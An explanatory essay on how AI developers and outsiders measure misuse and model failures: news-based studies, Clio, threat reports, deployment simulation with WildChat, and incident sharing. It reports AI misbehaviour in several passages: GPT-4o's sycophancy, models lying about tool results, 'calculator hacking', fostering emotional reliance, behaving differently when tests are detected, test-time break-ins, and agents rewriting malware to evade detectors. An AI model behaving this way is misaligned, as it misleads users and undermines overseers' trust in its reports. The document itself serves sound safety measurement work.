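A developer can test for a rival's failure only if it hears about it, and outsiders learn of many such failures from the news. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, analysed 191 cases that appeared in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The team found them with a tool that scans millions of news sites, blogs and social media posts, and by manually searching for words such as "deepfake". Two researchers read each report and recorded the tactics it described and, where they could guess it, the culprit's goal.

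In nearly nine in ten cases, people used the normal features of AI tools, such as imitating a voice. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from products and services (21%), fraud (18%) and harassment (about 6%).

Those figures are of limited use to a company with a text chatbot, because text accounted for only 78 of the 258 matches Marchal and colleagues found between tactics and the material they used. The rest were images, audio and video. The study also left out malfunctions that nobody caused on purpose, so it doesn't cover failure modes.

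Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world attacks on AI systems themselves. One was a tool that lets artists spoil their images as training data for companies that copy them, and the other was an uncensored chatbot. ChatGPT's users published working jailbreaks within about a day of its launch in 2022, but all four jailbreaks in the study's collection came from research or testing. A developer that used the collection to measure prevalence would wrongly conclude that ordinary users almost never jailbreak chatbots. Marchal and colleagues warn against using it this way, because jailbreaks may happen often without attracting publicity.

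### From misuse to news story

For a case of misuse to end up in such a study, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved and think it worth publishing. Each step removes some kinds of misuse much more often than others. An example with invented numbers shows how far this can distort a count:

| Kind of misuse | Cases | Noticed | Recognised as AI | Published | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
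| Fake recordings of politicians | 100 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36 |
| Scams translated by AI | 100,000 | 20% | 1% | 1% | 2 |

The scams are a thousand times as common but produce one-eighteenth as many stories. A developer could correct for this if it knew what percentage of each kind of misuse gets reported, but outsiders can't measure that.

A scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how the second step can fail. The scammers invented law firms that offered to recover money people had lost to fraud. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had publicly warned about the scam. But the scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate their messages, and a victim can't tell from a fluent letter whether a machine wrote it.

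Companies can also keep cases to themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who had asked chatbots about biological weapons and poisons. Outsiders learned of these cases because people familiar with them talked to a journalist. Those sources said OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. US law doesn't generally require companies to report such requests.

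Marchal and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases, including that the press favours sensational stories and that companies may keep attacks private. Their list of tactics is more reliable than their percentages, but it can still omit a kind of misuse that rarely gets past the first step.

### How Clio searches private conversations

A developer's logs include conversations that nobody complained or wrote about. But a company can't have people read millions of chats, and users tell chatbots things they would not want staff to see. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to look for patterns instead.

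In Clio, a model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Clio turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups the lists using k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

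Next, a model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad group such as "writing assistance" and work down to a specific one, such as help with a dark comedy. Before the analyst sees anything, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information.

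To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put them in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be messier, so Clio may be less accurate on them. Anthropic estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so even a small AI companion company could afford something similar.

Anthropic used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and belonged to one spam operation. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed both networks.

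Anthropic also used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A version of Claude scored a random sample of chats from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers looked for groups with high scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If every conversation in the second group broke the rules, a company that counted only flags would count about a third of this misuse. That would matter a great deal to a company that makes AI companions, because its users come for role-play.

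The classifiers missed some misuse and also flagged harmless content, such as job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A raw count of flags can therefore be too high for one kind of misuse and too low for another.

Anthropic treated Claude's scores as correct in this comparison, so it couldn't find misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed. An unflagged conversation also isn't necessarily successful misuse, because Claude may have refused the request.

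Clio is poor at finding rare misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives the example of discarding groups of fewer than 50 conversations. With that limit, a company would need about 500,000 conversations before a misuse that occurs once in 10,000 could form its own group. By the 3/*p* rule, the misuse would usually occur at least once in 30,000 conversations, but Clio's summaries would not show it.

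When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the limit on group size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts and read the conversations that Anthropic has flagged. This makes smaller patterns visible but reduces the privacy that Clio was meant to protect. Clio still doesn't help with a single conversation that resembles no other.

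Clio's results from the months before the 2024 US elections differ sharply from press reports. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, whereas many of the political cases in the media study involved fake images and recordings. This is partly because Claude mainly writes text. Anthropic's rules also prohibit campaigning altogether, so a request for a harmless campaign leaflet counted as misuse.

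### What companies publish about misuse

Threat reports show outsiders only part of what companies find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biology.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft had already published a report on the hotel method in July 2026. Anthropic could add that the group used Claude for almost every stage of its work, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

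A developer can learn from a threat report that a kind of operation is possible, but not how common it is. Anthropic says the cases in its reports "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Journalists choose stories in much the same way, so threat reports share one of the main biases of the news even though they draw on private logs.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the claims. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution behind the application. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, notes that Anthropic did not say what the institution was, and quotes a complaint on X that the company keeps making claims that "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair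 here, because outsiders can't judge the suspicion without knowing the institution. The espionage case is easier to believe because Microsoft described part of it independently.

Published cases are also few compared with the misuse companies deal with. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024. But according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for just one kind of misuse, training rival models on its models' outputs.

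Even a complete list of banned accounts would cover only the people a company caught. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If careful attackers are harder to catch, the people behind those accounts will be less careful on average than attackers in general, but nobody can measure the difference from the banned accounts alone.

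### Is companionship the top use, or 2% of messages?

Public posts and private logs seem to differ most on companionship. In April 2025, Harvard Business Review published Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of 100 uses of generative AI, based mainly on posts on Reddit and other sites. He ranked therapy and companionship first. That September, Chatterji and colleagues reported from ChatGPT's logs that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. They suggested that the posts behind the ranking were unrepresentative.

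The ranking has the same weakness as the companion-app posts that Fabes collected. Few people would write on Reddit about asking a chatbot to reword an email, but someone whose chatbot helped them through a divorce is more likely to post about it. So a ranking of posts will overrepresent uses that people find moving or surprising.

But the two sources also measure different things. Zao-Sanders covered generative AI in general, including companion products. Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's consumer plans, excluding users who said they were under 18 and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. A person's reason for writing can also be hard to classify. A lonely user may ask for a recipe every evening because they want company, but those messages will count as cooking.

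A small share of messages can also come from a large share of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone sends 100 messages a week and one user in five devotes 10 of them to personal troubles. Those messages make up 2% of the total, though 20% of users send them. On a service as large as ChatGPT, 1.9% of messages is more than 47 million a day.

The logs are much better evidence of how people divide their time on ChatGPT, and they don't support the idea that companionship is its main use. In Anthropic's count for Claude, a similarly low 2.9% of conversations sought emotional support, advice or companionship. The ranking is better read as a list of uses that people care enough about to describe in public. Neither the ranking nor the logs are a good forecast of the mix of requests the companion company will receive.

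### How many users are in crisis?

Newspapers had described people who became delusional or suicidal while using chatbots, but these stories could not show how common such crises were. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its own logs that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

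OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measured them could have a large effect on the numbers. The reason is that a detector examines far more people without the condition than with it. Let *p* be the true share of users with signs of psychosis, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *e* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then

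$$\text{flagged share} = s\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

If *p* is 0.07%, *s* is 90% and *e* is 0.1%, the detector flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and about six in ten of those flags are wrong. If *e* is only 0.01%, the detector flags about 0.07%, which is very close to the true share. A detector that wrongly flags one person in a thousand is therefore far too inaccurate for this purpose, even though that error rate sounds low.

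The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made these people worse. Some would have been suicidal whether or not they used it, and some may have turned to it because they already were. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, and its logs don't include those people.

Even deciding whether the model failed takes some judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate the model's answers in difficult conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. So both *P* and *f* are uncertain here, although the developer is far better placed to estimate them than anyone else.

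The figures are still useful for planning. If the companion company had 100,000 weekly users and ChatGPT's rates, about 150 users would show signs of suicidal planning each week. Its users may be lonelier than ChatGPT's, so the number could well be higher. The company should prepare for these conversations before it launches, even though it can't yet say how many there will be.

### What happens outside the chat

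A developer's logs record what people ask for, but usually not what they do with the answers. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without that help. A company that measured its safeguards by refusals would have counted this as a success, even though the refusal apparently did not stop the campaign.

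OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user came back with reports about it. Its investigators needed public evidence to make sense of their own logs, so they searched public websites and found activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports.

In another operation described in the report, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably mattered more than the text. Two requests that look identical in the logs can therefore have very different consequences.

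Outsiders sometimes notice an operation before the developer does. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam network in Cambodia. The scammers' conversations suggested they had dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify this, and the total losses remain unknown.

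A developer's logs also include lies that users tell their bosses. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for but had not been involved in.

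If OpenAI had taken those reports at face value, it would have overestimated what the operators achieved. It still rated the operation five on a six-point scale of impact, higher than any it had disrupted before, because of evidence that the operation had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

### Misuse spread over several companies

A developer sees even less when people divide their work between AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several models. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI would see only the request to describe a scene, and the other company would see only the request for a video.

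Spreading requests across several companies can defeat safeguards that depend on volume. Suppose three companies each investigate an account after 10 suspicious requests. Someone with 24 such requests could avoid investigation by sending 8 to each company instead of all 24 to one. The companies would have to share data to notice the combined total.

When people run AI models on their own machines, no company has logs to examine. Staff of the Chinese campaign described in OpenAI's February report used models this way. A developer also can't count the requests that people take elsewhere after a refusal.

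Logs can also lead a developer to blame the wrong party. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that identifies a customer to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked only at the account name would have blamed the company for the attacks.

### When users like the fault

User ratings can mislead a developer even when nobody is hiding anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

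The following week, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.66. If they count for 50%, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

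Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. The trial could not expose the fault because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause the fault. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely, but it would not have revealed the fault either.

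Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the user trial and standard tests looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch specifically measured sycophancy.

Public sources were a better guide to the fault in OpenAI's update than the ratings were. OpenAI did not need its own users to learn that people reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already reported that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Soon after the release, people posted examples of the update's absurd praise online, where any competitor could read them.

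The danger is even greater for the companion company, because a lonely user may give the highest rating to a character that agrees with everything he says and urges him to drop his friends. The company could discover this before launch by having testers play lonely users and asking people who aren't charmed by the character to judge its replies.

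## How well do public conversations predict failures among one's own users?

Testers who play lonely users have to guess what lonely people will write. A developer with an existing product can instead run its users' real conversations through a new model, and a developer without one can try the same with conversations published by others. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried both methods and compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Their study seems to be the most direct measurement of how much accuracy a developer loses by using public conversations instead of its own.

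### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. For example, to predict how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2, the company draws a random sample of GPT-5.2's conversations and removes identifying details. In each conversation, it picks a message from the user and deletes everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. Another model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After release, OpenAI grades GPT-5.4's real replies the same way and compares the two rates.

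In the earlier formula, *P* comes from the old conversations and *f* comes from the new model, so nobody has to list the kinds of request or estimate their shares.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover ways the model misleads the user, such as claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

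The study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and users who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well choose a Temporary Chat, so the study may undercount deliberate misuse. Comparing forecasts with real rates can't reveal the undercount, because both leave out the same conversations.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model may behave better when it can tell. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when judging whether transcripts came from tests, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Artificial conversations are hard to make realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute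 and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), judges found 95% of one set of automated audits less realistic than matching transcripts of real use.

### Did the forecasts come true?

Williams and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's older tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, so the researchers used past releases to convert the test scores into forecasts. For the second method, they assumed that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

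The simulation correctly predicted whether a failure's real rate would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the categories that the older tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

Those last two percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the older tests for that topic, so they couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the older tests got 7. The simulation still looks better, but the gap is 90% against 70% rather than 92% against 54%.

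Half of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. Some were much worse, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
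| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something, was 21 times too low. The forecast for emotional reliance, the failure that should most worry a company offering AI companions, was three times too low and in the wrong direction.

On average, the simulation scored no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, though it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. But a developer that assumes no change will never get a warning, and one launching its first product has no previous rates to use.

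OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, which is slightly generous. The researchers registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the simulator and before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their own method. The advantage over the older tests was then only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and with the original March forecasts it would not have been (*p* = 0.13). Few companies publish this much about their own errors, and doing so makes the other results easier to trust.

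### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users start asking for different things or because the simulator doesn't behave like the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then replayed its users' conversations in the simulator and had GPT-5.4 reply again. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real failure rate had to come from the simulator or from chance. To measure the effect of changes in the requests alone, they also compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's users with its replies to its own users.

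Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed.

Tools are a harder problem because a web search may return something different a month later, and an untested model could delete real files. For coding tasks, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, a judge mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that information, the rate was 11.6%.

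A product's mix of requests may still matter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were versions of the same product, released months apart, and OpenAI simulated one using requests from the other's users. The companion company, however, would be using requests made to a different kind of product.

Even a single product's mix of users can change quickly. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and compared them with samples of conversations from all users. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of all tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers, who used the product differently from the start, while individual users barely changed their habits.

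If a developer launches to a small group first, its logs may show very accurately how those people use the system but still poorly predict how people who join six months later will use it.

### OpenAI's conversations against WildChat

Williams and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations.

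Suppose a service sends a million replies a day and a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000, or 100 times a day. A forecast with the average error for OpenAI's own data would be either 57 or 175 failures a day. With the average error for WildChat, it would be either 41 or 244. Either source is accurate enough to show that the company should expect dozens or hundreds of failures a day, not thousands.

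Individual forecasts can miss by much more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat on five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post from OpenAI, and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. For the same failure, that range runs from roughly 0.9 to 110 per 100,000.

WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. Predictions based on it were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer using it to decide whether a new version was safer than the old one would be wrong more than a third of the time.

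But old conversations could expose new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Sheahan and Carroll found it at a similar rate when they gave GPT-5.1 requests that people had written for models from 2023 and 2024. Those requests only had to include the kind of question that triggers the failure.

WildChat's predictions were least accurate for failures that involve tools or longer pieces of work, which its conversations mostly lack. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six such categories than for the rest. But they also report that the average error across all eight of their misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The two figures can't be the same kind of average, so although WildChat is plausibly weaker on these failures, it is unclear by how much.

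Outsiders also have less material to grade than OpenAI's graders, who could read the model's private reasoning. That reasoning sometimes shows that a false claim was not a mistake. When Williams and colleagues hid it, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Who wrote the WildChat conversations?

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports collecting about a million conversations through a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users didn't need an account but had to consent to the release of their chats. About 22% of conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China.

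Many people misbehaved in their chats even though they knew strangers might read them. Two automated detectors together flagged more than 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of those flagged by OpenAI's detector were sexual. Only 3.7% of messages were flagged by both, so a researcher's count of toxic messages depends heavily on the detector, even with access to every conversation.

The researchers also found users pasting in jailbreaks copied from the internet. The seven most prominent appeared almost 10,000 times. The most common, called Narotica, appeared 3,903 times from only 211 users, and about 62% of the replies to it were toxic. "Do Anything Now" had more users but produced toxic replies only 16% of the time. The media cases that Marchal and colleagues collected contained no such everyday jailbreaking, so published conversations are far better evidence of it than media reports.

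Other collections would give different results. OpenAI's detector flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat, about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which consists of ChatGPT conversations that people posted themselves. OpenAI's result for WildChat is therefore weak evidence of how well another public collection would predict failures among a developer's own users.

WildChat's users are also unusual in what they ask for. Hicke and Tomlinson compared a larger edition of the dataset with Bing Copilot's private logs. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Even WildChat's least active users behaved more like Copilot's most active users than its least active ones. WildChat also contains many near-identical prompts that appear to come from automated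 programs.

Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, since it belongs to a search engine and people mostly used it to look things up. Still, an average error of only 2.44 is surprising given such a large mismatch. One likely reason is that many failures can occur in almost any conversation. A model can make up facts in an essay, a travel plan or a piece of code, so the exact mix of tasks matters less for predicting made-up facts than for predicting sexual content.

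### What the comparison leaves out

The 2.44 measures only the accuracy lost by using other people's conversations, because OpenAI still tested its own models with its own safeguards and graders. A developer that copied a rival's published failure rate would be taking both *f* and *P* from elsewhere, and should expect a less accurate prediction.

WildChat's users were also talking to older OpenAI models, so the study doesn't test whether a developer can learn from a rival's users. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts failure rates better for OpenAI's models than for other companies', and only those companies have the private rates needed to find out.

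Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for bad behaviour in the responses. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. So a developer can use public prompts to examine a rival's model without seeing the rival's logs. But GPT-5.4 may be too lenient when grading other OpenAI models, and nobody has compared the WildChat ranking with how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

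The companion company could replay WildChat with its own app too, but it would have to adjust the results. OpenAI's detector flags about 5.4% of users' messages in WildChat as sexual. If the app fails on 2% of those, as in the earlier example, the replay would produce about 107 failures per 100,000 messages. If 40% of messages in the real app are sexual, the same failure rate would produce 800. The replay can give the company a reasonable first estimate of the failure rate on sexual messages, but not of the share of its own users' messages that are sexual.

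WildChat's conversations are also short, with only 3.7% going beyond ten exchanges. Someone who has talked to the same character every evening for a month may get replies that no WildChat conversation would provoke. Each replay covers only the next reply, so it can't show how the user would react to the new model's answer. But simulating longer exchanges didn't improve the forecasts much in OpenAI's early experiments.

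The method is also much better at measuring how a model behaves than at finding organised misuse, because the graders judge one reply at a time. They would miss a spam network like the one Anthropic found with Clio, in which each request looked harmless.

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing the model in September 2026, and that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. No other laboratory appears to have published a replication, so the figures of 1.75 and 2.44 still come from only one developer and one product. Anthropic has used WildChat differently, to let outside research partners practise before they worked with data from Claude's users.

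### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. To measure rarer failures, a developer could replay more conversations, or pick risky ones and correct for that selection. It could also extrapolate from near misses, as Jones and colleagues do.

Their method relies on a regularity in how risk grows. Let *Q(n)* be the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query that one would expect to find among *n*. They found that it roughly follows

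$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the developer estimates from its most dangerous test queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could therefore predict a serious weakness from 1,000 queries that had almost never produced a harmful answer.

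Forecasts that are too low matter because they may persuade a company to launch something dangerous. In Jones and colleagues' tests on misuse, their method underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, did so 72% of the time.

These tests required no users, because a version of Claude wrote the queries, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A company without users could try the same calculation with jailbreaks and questions from WildChat, although nobody seems to have checked how well that works.

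## What changes when developers share what they have seen?

Anyone can study WildChat because its users agreed to let strangers read their chats. Developers rarely publish their own users' conversations, but they can share what they learned from them. One company's evidence from its own deployment then becomes public evidence for the rest. Developers can share what they learned in several ways, each of which leaves out some of what they knew.

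### The 2022 recommendation to publish lessons

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) contains joint recommendations from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, all of which sold access to language models. The three companies recommend that developers publish the lessons they learn about safety and misuse, so that others can adopt them. They also recommend documenting known weaknesses, because prevention sometimes fails. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive statements, none of which included a promise to publish anything.

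The companies set no deadline and didn't define what counts as a lesson. Because they didn't ask for figures either, a developer can follow the recommendations by naming a kind of misuse without saying how common it is. Four years later, Kai Chen of OpenAI's alignment team said the industry still had no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

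### What an incident database records

Incident databases include failures that developers would prefer not to discuss. Sean McGregor, who described the AI Incident Database in a 2020 paper, wanted AI companies to have a shared record of failures, like the one in aviation, to help them avoid repeating those failures. The database groups reports about the same event under one numbered incident, with a title, a date and a short summary.

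The AI Incident Database's *Google Cloud* page, for example, lists a February 2026 incident involving Olive, a chatbot that answers support calls for the retailer Woolworths. Olive reportedly told anecdotes about an "angry mother" after an upgrade to Google's Gemini. A company that makes companion chatbots can learn from this that changing the model may change a character's personality in strange ways, but not how many of Olive's calls went wrong, because the customers who complained didn't know.

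Even when a developer publishes the numbers, a database may leave them out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' computer systems during tests. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) covers the break-ins, their cause and the similar OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic to search its test runs. It leaves out how many runs Anthropic searched (141,006), which readers need to work out a rate, and the name of the firm that built the tests, which was the detail in the announcement that other developers most needed.

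Nobody appears to have shown that incident databases prevent repeats. This would be hard to show, because there is no public record when a developer avoids a failure after reading about an earlier one. A rising count of incidents doesn't prove that the databases have failed, since there are also more products and more journalists watching them. Grok repeated much of what Tay had done, but that is weak evidence against databases, because xAI almost certainly knew about Tay without one.

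Research on railways gives a reason to expect modest effects. Railways relied heavily on recommendations from outside agencies, and a summary of press reports rarely contains such recommendations.

### Sharing with members only

Companies can privately share details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

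The companion company isn't a member, so it learns nothing directly from this. The agreement is also aimed at severe risks to public safety and national security, so a character that drives lonely users away from their friends is unlikely to qualify. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

### Flaws that affect several developers

If outside researchers find a jailbreak that works on many models but report it to only one company, the others remain exposed.

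Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, modelled on how software companies handle security holes. Researchers would file flaw reports in a standard format. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A shared coordinating body would pass each report to every developer it might concern.

An example with invented numbers shows why the coordinating body matters. Suppose a jailbreak works on ten products, and attackers who already know it use it 100 times a day on each. Once it is public, attackers use it 1,000 times a day on each product that hasn't fixed it. Each developer needs ten days to fix it.

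| Who hears first | Harmful uses before every product has the fix |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 100,000 |
| Four developers, then everyone after ten days | 70,000 |
| All ten developers, then everyone after ten days | 10,000 |

Secrecy helps little in the second row because six developers are still unprepared when the jailbreak becomes public. In the example, nobody leaks the report, but a leak becomes more likely as more companies receive it. A coordinating body would also have to decide which developers a flaw affects, and the evidence on transfer suggests that it would often be wrong unless it tested their models.

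### What the EU and California ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

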